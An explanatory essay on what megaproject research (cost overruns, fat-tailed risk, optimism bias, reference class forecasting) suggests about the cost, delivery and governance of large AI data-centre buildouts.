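# What megaproject evidence predicts about AI data-centre buildouts and their governance

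## AI data-centre programmes and the study of megaprojects

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest now under construction cost tens of billions of dollars each, and a single site can draw as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Megaproject researchers study projects on that scale, such as dams, railways, airports, the Olympic Games and national computer systems. They compare what promoters promised with what they delivered, and ask why projects that are going badly tend to continue. The delivery record helps to forecast whether AI data centres will open on time, at the planned cost and with enough paying customers. The research on why projects continue bears on whether companies and governments that have committed so much money will still be willing to pause, regulate or redirect AI.

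### What an AI data centre contains

The computers stand in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard AI rack from the chip company Nvidia holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre uses about 10 kilowatts. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the sites through satellite images and building permits. Engineers pack the chips tightly so they can exchange data quickly. Cables and switches link them within a rack and across a hall, and optical fibre links the site to the outside world.

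The chips use so much power in so small a space that moving air cannot carry away all the heat. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large machines outside the building release it to the atmosphere. Some of these machines evaporate water, while others blow air over refrigerator coils, which uses much less water. The machines make AI data centres easy to recognise from above, but cooling is a small part of the cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports figures from the brokerage Bernstein that put cooling at about 4 percent of total spending, compared with about 6 percent for generators and turbines and about 5 percent for transformers.

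Data centres usually draw electricity from the grid through a substation on or near the site. Many developers also install gas turbines because these can be running before the grid connection is ready. Electricity that a site generates for itself is called on-site or "behind-the-meter" power. Diesel generators provide backup during outages.

These parts age at very different rates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as telling investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. About 65 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on the six-year equipment. These useful lives are the periods over which a company spreads an asset's cost in its accounts, and a chip may stop being worth the electricity it uses before or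 after that period ends.

The difference matters a good deal for what a site costs to keep. Epoch AI modelled a typical one-gigawatt site and converted purchase prices into yearly costs with a standard formula, the capital recovery factor:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life of the asset in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks, so each dollar spent on them costs 24 cents a year, and 0.13 for facilities. On these assumptions, the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

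The computers train AI models and run them. To train a model, the chips process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, continues for as long as people use it. The same chips can generally do both tasks, and neither has to be done near users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. Companies therefore build where they can get power, and a project that meets resistance in one place can often move to another.

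### The size of the buildout

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run data centres at very large scale. In October 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks the companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

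The total is a rough measure of AI construction. It covers spending worldwide and includes things that have little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud computing arm, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the third quarter. The total leaves out other large builders, such as Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI.

Estimates of data-centre investment as a share of GDP depend on what they include. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve projected that US investment in data centres, including equipment, would rise from a yearly rate of $60 billion at the end of 2024 to about $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. That is a little over 1 percent of US GDP, which is somewhat more than $30 trillion a year. A Brookings paper, as described in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure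 Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, gives a much higher average of 3.63 percent of GDP through 2032, and a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025. Those figures are for a scenario that mostly covers future years and includes power systems as well as data centres.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ranks the AI buildout among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history. Using a Federal Reserve model, he estimates that the buildout by itself has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because the United States imports most of what the companies are buying, and imports do not count towards GDP.

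The industry measures individual sites in gigawatts. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and a site of that size is called a gigawatt campus. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of building a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of power supplied to the computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the facility, land and utility works. Cooling and other overheads also draw power, so the cost per gigawatt of the site's total capacity is lower, typically $30 billion.

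Bernstein's figures are higher. Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the brokerage's October range as $34.6–39.5 billion. The top of that range is for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports that four months earlier Bernstein had put a Vera Rubin site at about $47 billion, partly because its analysts expected memory prices to rise steeply. The public evidence allows little more precision than a range of $30–47 billion for a gigawatt campus.

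Epoch AI has counted 99 AI data-centre sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. It estimates that its database covers a little under half of the AI computing capacity in operation.

### Who builds, who pays and who rents

A data centre often bears the name of a company that did not build it, and its user may not own it. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building a campus where Oracle supplies computing capacity to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Amazon built a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, another AI developer. xAI builds for itself. Alphabet's finance chief said in March 2026 that the company mostly builds its own data centres but leases some. Microsoft relies on outside suppliers, and their late deliveries led it to cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. The terms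 on which AI developers rent from hyperscalers are often secret, and outsiders frequently cannot tell who is using a given building.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for most of the buildout from their operating cash flow. But in June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

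Outside investors are playing a larger part in financing data centres. Meta is putting up 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) links Nvidia's own $500 billion capital initiative to an effort to present computing capacity as a form of infrastructure. Private infrastructure funds raised about $200 billion worldwide last year, according to London Business School's *AI infrastructure*, far less than the $600–800 billion that hyperscalers invest annually. Pension funds and insurers remain cautious. Outside financing affects governance because one party may decide to halt a project while another bears most of the loss.

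### What megaproject researchers measure

The usual definition, from *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014), is that a megaproject typically costs a billion dollars or more, takes many years to develop and build, involves many public and private parties, and affects millions of people. Bent Flyvbjerg was the founding chair of major programme management at Oxford University's Saïd Business School, and the group around him there has been the main centre of the field. The group collects data on large numbers of finished projects and statistically compares each project's outcome with its forecast.

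Megaproject researchers measure cost overrun, schedule overrun and benefit shortfall. Cost overrun is actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus one, after removing inflation. By Flyvbjerg's count, nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget. Schedule overrun is the same calculation for time. A dam that was planned to take 10 years and took 14.5 has a schedule overrun of 45 percent, which was the average for dams in early results from Oxford. Benefit shortfall is the amount by which use or revenue falls below the forecast that justified the project.

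The size of an overrun depends on the baseline. The convention is to measure from the estimates at the decision to build, when the project is formally approved. A promoter's first public figure tends to be lower than that and the final contract price higher, so a critic who measures from the first figure and a defender who measures from the contract price can report very different overruns for the same bridge, both correctly calculated.

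AI data centres fit the definition of a megaproject well on cost but less well on time. Epoch AI estimated that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity, based partly on companies' own projections. A harder problem is finding a baseline from which to measure overruns. A government usually publishes the estimate on which it approved a railway, but a company's board seldom does the same for a data centre. Outsiders see announcements, which a company may make before it has decided to build, and Brandsaas and colleagues found that developers had historically abandoned about a third of planned US data-centre projects. Campuses also open in phases, so a project can have several possible completion dates. And because computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost, switching to newer chips after approval can raise the final bill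 even if nobody misjudged the construction.

### Halting construction and halting development

This research raises two separate questions about AI data centres, whether the projects will arrive as promised and whether their existence will change later decisions about AI. A campus might open on time and still make its owners hostile to any limit on its use. Flyvbjerg lists early overcommitment to one concept as a common feature of megaprojects, and says it leaves the alternatives poorly examined and leads to further commitment later. This is called lock-in, which means that earlier commitments make other options hard to choose even when they would be better.

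The later decisions may be to pause, regulate or redirect an activity. Pausing means stopping it temporarily, with the option of resuming. Regulating means letting it continue under conditions. Redirecting means using its money, people or equipment for something else. Each decision can apply to building data centres or to developing more capable AI, as in these invented cases.

| | Construction of data centres | Development of AI |
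|---|---|---|
| Pause | A state approves no new sites for two years | A laboratory trains no larger model for six months |
| Regulate | A permit limits water use and noise | A law requires safety tests before release |
| Redirect | A developer fits out a planned AI hall for ordinary cloud computing | A laboratory moves chips and staff to safety research |

A construction moratorium is a temporary government ban on approving or connecting new data centres. Singapore had one from 2019 to 2022 because of the electricity and land that data centres use, though existing sites kept operating. A development pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models, whether or not data centres keep running. The best-known proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful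 than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, but they did not stop.

Neither kind of halt brings about the other. Under a moratorium on new approvals, developers could still use existing capacity and, depending on how the ban was written, finish the sites under construction. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could need the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Microsoft's Fairwater site alone would hold the equivalent of 5 million when complete. Owners could also replace the chips in existing halls. According to Bernstein, a Vera Rubin rack computes 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor and uses roughly twice the power. A moratorium would still slow AI development if it lasted long enough for computing capacity to run short, but the effect would be indirect and delayed.

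A development pause would leave existing models in use, so data centres would still have work to do. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Customers would therefore probably pay to use the chips that a pause freed from training, at least at first. It is less certain that investors would keep financing new sites, because many of the plans assume that more capable models will bring in more revenue.

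## How often megaprojects miss their targets, and why

Until about 2000, researchers comparing the forecast and final costs of large projects mostly had single cases or small samples, and they disagreed about whether the forecasts were accurate. For *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl spent four years assembling the first sample large enough for proper statistical tests.

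### The record

The sample contains 258 railway, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices. In 86 percent of them, costs exceeded the estimate made at the time of the decision to build.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
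| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual projects scatter around the average, is large. Many of the projects are too small to count as megaprojects. The cheapest cost $1.5 million, and the small ones are typically stretches of road. The study found no sign that estimates had improved in 70 years.

Railways also delivered fewer benefits than forecast. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, compares forecast and actual traffic for 208 projects in 14 countries. Railways carried, on average, 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic averaged 9.5 percent above forecast, although half of the road forecasts were too high or too low by more than 20 percent. A railway with the average cost overrun and the average traffic shortfall carries about a third as many passengers per dollar as promised.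 This figure is rough because the two averages come from different sets of railways.

Flyvbjerg's group later added other kinds of projects to its database. By 2023, when he and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, it held more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5 percent of them went over budget, over schedule or both, and the mean cost overrun was 62 percent. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, quotes the book as saying that the group measured overruns against the final business case, just before the go-ahead, and left out inflation. Using an early business case and including inflation would sometimes make the overruns several times larger.

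The 91.5 percent figure counts projects that kept to their budgets but finished late as misses. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports a fuller breakdown from Alexander Budzier, Flyvbjerg's colleague at Oxford, given when the database had passed 22,000 projects. It found that 50 percent came in at or under budget, 8 percent did so and were on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. So 42 percent of projects kept to their budgets but finished late.

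These rates depend heavily on which projects are in the sample. Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* reports that only 27 percent of the 3,022 projects in an earlier Oxford sample came in on or under budget. The newer data include many information technology (IT) projects, which keep to their budgets more often than railways do.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. According to Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild*, about 41 percent of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But 18 percent of the IT projects overran by more than half, and the average overrun among those was 453 percent. For nuclear plants, the 2023 book puts the share with overruns that large at 55 percent and their average overrun at 204 percent. A nuclear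 plant is therefore likely to have a large overrun, while an IT project will probably have none but has a nearly one-in-five chance of a very large one.

A 2025 paper by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University covers 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. It extends Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent's *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (2014), which covered 401. The average project in the 2025 paper cost about 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned, as Hurley reports for the university. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* breaks the cost results down by technology.

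| Technology | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 102.5% |
| Hydropower | 36.7% |
| Geothermal | 20.7% |
| Coal, oil and gas plants | 9.7% |
| Solar | −2.2% |
| Transmission lines | −3.6% |

Nuclear projects also took 64 percent longer than planned on average, while solar projects stayed close to schedule. Together the 662 projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of 67 percent. This is much higher than the average project's overrun because projects with larger budgets had larger percentage overruns. Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk rose sharply above a capacity of 1,561 megawatts. Large dams and nuclear plants with several reactors often exceed that capacity, but few solar farms do, so some of the increase may be due to technology rather than size. Most energy projects are far smaller than that, and pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest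 investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) notes that the study included power plants of one megawatt or more.

The technologies rank in nearly the same order in Flyvbjerg's database. The mean overrun is 120 percent for nuclear power and 1 percent for solar, and Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* reports that transmission lines rank second to solar among all project types. Flyvbjerg attributes the difference to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so a crew repeats the same few steps and can correct a mistake in the first row before building the second. A nuclear plant has a huge number of custom parts that must all work together, and it sells no electricity until it is finished.

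### Fat tails

A distribution of overruns has a fat tail when extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found this pattern in a sample of 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27 percent, but one project in six overran by 200 percent on average. Those projects alone add about 33 points to the sample average, so the rest, taken together, must have come in slightly under budget.

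The usual mathematical description of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here X is the final cost divided by the estimate, so a project with X = 2 cost twice as much as planned. The tail starts at m. The exponent α sets how quickly extreme results become rare, and a lower α means a fatter tail. If m is 1 and α is 2, the chance that a project costs more than ten times its estimate is (1/10)², or 1 percent. If α is 1 instead, the chance is 10 percent.

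At α = 1 the mean is infinite. Half of the projects cost between one and two times the estimate, a quarter cost two to four times, an eighth cost four to eight times, and so on. Each band contains half as many projects as the one before, but they cost twice as much, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, and there is no last band. The table shows how much each band adds for three values of α.

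| Final cost ÷ estimate | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| All bands | 2.00 | no limit | no limit |

When α is greater than 1, the contributions shrink and the mean is αm/(α − 1). When α is 1 or less, the mean is not finite. In the 2025 comparison, IT was the only one of the 23 project types with an α of 1 or less, at 0.92.

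Any actual list of projects has an average, but the average keeps jumping as the list gets longer. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses cost data on 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, while the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. One small job to customise workflow software had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That job alone raises the sample's average overrun by six percentage points.

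The evidence that IT cost overruns have a fat tail is stronger than the evidence that they have no mean. The 2022 paper reported an exponent of 2.3, but it defined the exponent differently, and the equivalent α in the formula above is 1.3. At that value the mean exists, but the variance does not. The equivalent α fell below 1, where the mean no longer exists, only when the tail was started much further out, at about seven times the estimate. Real project costs are also finite, because owners eventually run out of money or give up. The paper excluded projects that owners had terminated, so its data cannot show at what cost this usually happens. In practice, the average of past IT overruns is a poor basis for setting a reserve.

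These were mostly business software projects, such as accounting, personnel and supply-chain systems, and the median estimate was $0.7 million. The paper suggests that the tail arises because the parts of such systems depend on one another. A fault in one component forces changes in connected components, which may force changes in others. These changes usually stop early but occasionally spread through the whole system. The paper's computer simulation of this process produced a similar distribution, which makes the explanation plausible, though other processes can also generate power laws.

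### Why the estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected the most charitable explanation, honest error, because it didn't fit the 2002 transport sample. Estimators do lack data, and nobody knows exactly what rock a tunnel will go through. But if that were the whole explanation, overestimates would be about as common as underestimates, and forecasts would get better with experience. Neither was true in the sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that planners cannot foresee which problem will hit a given project. They say planners could still use other projects to allow for the likelihood of some problem, and usually don't.

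Optimism bias is the tendency to expect one's own plans to go better than similar plans usually have. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did much of the research on it, described an example from his own work. He and some colleagues planned to write a textbook and thought it would take about two years. Kahneman asked one of them, who had seen other groups try the same thing, how those groups had done. He said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The group ignored this and carried on, and the book took eight years.

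Flyvbjerg did not at first attribute much of infrastructure overruns to optimism. In 2009 he argued that the experiments on optimism mostly involved simple tasks outside professional life, and that a whole profession was unlikely to make the same mistake for decades without learning from it. The second argument assumes that forecasters find out how wrong they were. A railway may open ten years after someone estimates its cost, and the estimator has often moved on by then, so I would not expect even people who were trying to be accurate to learn much.

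The other suspected cause is deliberate understatement, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Promoters compete for limited funds, a low estimate helps them win, and they are seldom penalised when the real cost emerges. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit schemes. Many told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. One had repeatedly lowered cost estimates and raised passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in retirement that "the first budget is really just a down payment".

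Private investors also receive forecasts that prove too optimistic. Eurotunnel's 1987 share prospectus for the Channel Tunnel suggested that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget, and revenues were half the forecast.

The 2002 paper concluded that lying best explains the pattern, but acknowledged that it had no final proof. Lopsided errors do not show what the estimators believed. Wachs's interviews are better evidence of intent, but they cover few projects, and he described most of his evidence as circumstantial. By 2023 Flyvbjerg was giving weight to both psychology and politics, with psychology mattering most when little is at stake and politics mattering more as the money grows.

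Selection can produce overruns even when nobody lies. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg argues that the projects promoters make look best on paper win approval and then have the largest overruns and shortfalls. He is describing inflated business cases, but choosing among honest ones can have a similar effect. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two equally useful bridges, each of which will really cost $100 million. An unbiased estimator is equally likely to put each one at $80 million or $120 million, and the ministry picks the cheaper estimate. In three cases out of four, it approves a bridge at $80 million and later pays 25 percent more. The average overrun is about 15 percent, compared with about 4 percent if the ministry had picked at random. So the lopsided errors in the transport data do not by themselves rule out honest mistakes. Early lock-in to a single design can also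 add to overruns.

In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) found that IT projects tended to have larger cost overruns when their leaders thought them unique. They asked the leaders of 219 completed projects how far they agreed, on a scale of one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1 to 9). The estimated risk of an overrun of 76 percent or more rose from 1 percent at the bottom of the scale to 37 percent at the top. The ratings were not significantly linked to delays.

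Few of the projects seem to have been unusual. The researchers checked the 59 that scored seven or more and found a similar earlier or simultaneous project for each. A manager at one logistics company gave the top score to the first installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, although the company was already running the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

The study's weakness is that the researchers questioned managers after their projects had finished. A manager whose budget has tripled has a good reason to say that nothing could have prepared him for it. The researchers admit that their statistics cannot rule this out, though they think the bias mostly came before the overruns. The usual remedy, forecasting from a reference class of completed projects, is sensible in either case.

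### The dispute over the data

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a critique of this work in 2018, and Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied. Love, Ahiaga-Dagbui and other critics have raised objections about the baseline, changes of scope and the choice of projects. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had already addressed versions of the first two in 2002.

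Engineers have usually not finished the detailed design when a project is approved. Estimates improve as they settle quantities and receive bids, so critics think it unfair to judge forecasters by the early figure. Flyvbjerg's side replies that politicians or investors commit the money on the basis of that figure, so a better estimate comes too late to help them, and that projects can be compared only if they are all measured in the same way. Using the early figure seems right for judging whether to trust an estimate at approval, but an overrun against it does not show that the builders performed badly.

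Changes of scope are harder to deal with. During the building of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, the authorities added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences. Part of the overrun therefore paid for a better railway than the one the city had approved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they know will be needed, because the project then looks cheaper. No doubt both happen, but the averages in the 2002 paper do not separate the cost of additions from the extra cost of what was originally planned, so we cannot use them to work out how much each contributes.

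The researchers used whatever projects they could get data on. They found cost data for 343 transport projects, dropped 85 because the data were poor, and collected primary data on only 37 of the rest. Most of the others came from earlier studies, including reports by national auditors. If auditors prefer to investigate projects in trouble, the sample will overstate typical cost overruns. But owners also tend to hide embarrassing figures, which would make the sample understate them. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

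The IT data are somewhat better protected against selection bias. Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records may well run their projects better than most. But about half of the sample came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and the fat tail looked much the same there. Budzier also has a commercial interest, as chief executive of Oxford Global Projects, which advises governments and project teams on these risks.

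This makes the agreement with Sovacool and Ryu valuable. Two research groups found that nuclear projects roughly double in cost on average while solar projects come in close to budget, and a dispute about baselines is unlikely to explain a gap of 100 percentage points. The differences between project types are the most secure finding in this literature. The finding that railways, bridges and tunnels have substantial average overruns also holds, as a comparison of approval estimates with final bills.

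Some of the broader claims do not hold up. "Nine out of ten go over budget" is true of the transport sample, but half of the projects in the group's own larger database met their budgets, and IT projects come in under budget about as often as over. The claim that forecasters never learn is also too strong. Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* quotes Sovacool and Ryu's finding that cost escalation in energy projects has declined since 1976, and Power Magazine attributes the improvement to learning in modular technologies such as solar and wind. It is still unknown how much of the remaining bias is dishonest.

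### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought bad forecasts could be a good thing. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that planners underestimate both a project's difficulty and their own ability to solve problems. The first mistake leads them to start projects they would otherwise have refused. Once they are committed, the difficulties force them to be inventive, and the project succeeds. He called this the hiding hand, because it hides difficulties that would have put planners off. The Cato Institute's *Megaprojects Over Budget, Over Time, Over and Over* also attributes to him a cruder argument, that nothing would ever get built if people knew the real costs in advance.

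*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) covers 2,062 public projects of eight types, from dams and power plants to roads and rail. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits lower in all eight categories, according to Conversable Economist's summary, *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021). So the typical project did not fit Hirschman's account, in which benefits beat their forecasts by enough to make up for the extra cost.

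The test compares benefits with forecasts, so it can miss benefits that nobody thought to forecast. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its estimate and took 14 years instead of five. It is now one of the best-known buildings in the world, and no attendance forecast from the 1950s would have captured its value to the city. Hirschman's story may well be true of some projects, but it is a poor reason to approve one. Nobody can tell at the time of approval whether a project will turn out like the Opera House or like the Channel Tunnel, and funding one with a falsely low estimate leaves less money for projects that would have returned more.

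## Choosing the right comparison for an AI data centre

Reference class forecasting corrects a new project's estimate by looking at how far similar projects missed theirs, rather than by listing everything that could go wrong at one site. If half of the similar projects ran more than a third over budget, the new one has an even chance of doing the same, unless hard evidence shows it is different. The forecast depends heavily on which projects count as similar, and an AI data centre is partly a building, partly a power station and partly a computer system.

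### How the method works

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) shows the steps. The forecaster begins by choosing the reference class. Few nuclear waste stores exist, so the researchers also looked at other nuclear projects. The two groups had similar cost overruns up to about 300 percent, and the researchers pooled them. They then sorted the overruns from smallest to largest and calculated what share of projects had stayed within each level. The owner decides what risk of overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called the uplift, to the estimate:

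budget = estimate × (1 + Q(1 − p))

Here p is the acceptable risk, and Q(1 − p) is the overrun that a share 1 − p of past projects did not exceed. The table applies the study's uplifts to a hypothetical waste store estimated to cost $1 billion.

| Acceptable risk of overrun | Cost uplift | Budget | Schedule uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | $1.67 billion | 40% |
| 20% | 202% | $3.02 billion | 104% |

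Cutting the risk from 50 to 20 percent adds another $1.35 billion, because so many nuclear projects have very large overruns.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, also estimated uplifts for hydroelectric dams, as part of an inquiry into a troubled Canadian dam. Adding 34 percent to a dam's budget left a 50 percent risk of overrun, and adding 104 percent left a 20 percent risk. They recommend the higher uplift for a single large project. For an owner with many projects, they think the lower one is often sufficient, because projects that come in under budget will help pay for the others. That works only if the average overrun is close to the median of 34 percent, but the average for dams was 96 percent. A government that added 34 percent to the budget of every dam in a large programme should therefore expect to spend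 almost 50 percent more than the raised total.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier also warn that past overruns must be measured from the same baseline as the new estimate. The most common mistake is to measure past overruns from signed contracts and apply them to an estimate made earlier, when much less was known. Outsiders can easily make this mistake with AI data centres because the estimates used to approve them are seldom public.

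The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* cites studies of 420 Turkish building projects, a dam and British offshore wind farms in which the method improved on conventional estimates. According to the report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a class. Budzier's consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, wrote the report, so its assessment of the method is not independent. *The C-BA method*, by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, lists less favourable results. In one study, the method was the worst way of setting a reserve when the class was not specific enough. In another, experts' biases influenced which projects they put in the class.

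*Reference Class Forecasting*, by Oxford Global Projects, reports a median cost overrun of 47 percent for pressurised water reactors and 119 percent for boiling water reactors, the two most common designs. A promoter who wants approval will prefer to be compared with pressurised water reactors. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer projects to compare against. The firm had data on 202 reactors, but cost overruns for only seven first-of-a-kind ones, which it considered too few for a reliable forecast.

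### Repeated buildings, one-off connections

The record of solar farms suggests that projects made of repeated parts tend to have small overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) tried to test this on their 11,011 projects in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. They classed solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines as "modular natives", meaning things built by repeating a basic unit. The average cost overrun was 12 percent for this group and 54 percent for the other 19 project types. The tail exponent α was 2.63 for the modular group and 0.97 for the rest, so only the modular group had a finite mean.

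The test is weaker than it looks. The researchers had no accepted measure of modularity, so they ranked the project types by overrun, noticed that the best performers were modular, and classified the top four as modular natives. Groups chosen this way were bound to differ in overrun. The cutoff separates pipelines, with an average overrun of 14 percent, from roads, with 15 percent. IT projects also make up about half of the group not classified as modular, so their unusually fat tail strongly affects the comparison.

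A module is a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another and only weakly on the parts of other modules. Racks and halls in a data centre repeat, and a campus can open in phases. But the halls share power, cooling and network systems, and a fault or late change in one of these systems can hold up the halls that depend on it.

*Data Centres* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that UK customers frequently revise their specifications during construction because the technology has moved on. The second building on a campus may therefore differ from the first, even if both started from the same drawings. A second DLA Piper article (2025) says that builders often start before the design is complete, and that late changes cause more disruption on very large campuses, where more firms have to coordinate. *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction*, by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, adds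 that many trades work in the same rooms, so one late handover delays the next. Builders also have less experience with the liquid cooling that AI racks need.

The British Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* recommends adding at most 4 percent to the construction time of a standard building and at most 39 percent for a non-standard one. A data-centre hall could reasonably go in either category.

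Power supply is the part most likely to be new. Some of the equipment is highly repetitive, such as the more than 500 identical gas engines that the research firm SemiAnalysis describes at an off-grid OpenAI campus in Texas. But the fuel supply may still be a one-off. Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW Oracle campus in New Mexico, was to run on fuel cells, which are among the most modular ways to generate power, but they all depended on one gas pipeline. The state's top land official rejected that pipeline in July 2026. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the rejection could contribute to a delay of years.

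Power generated without a grid connection is also harder to control. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* describes a system in which the computers' demand could change by only about 1 percent per second, because a faster change would cause safety equipment to disconnect the generators. Batteries can smooth out the changes. Remote mines have used such systems reliably for years, but on a much smaller scale. Occam Edge, which sells risk analysis of power projects, was tracking 12 American campuses that planned to rely mainly on their own generation. Most had not started operating by July 2026, so they cannot yet serve as a reference class.

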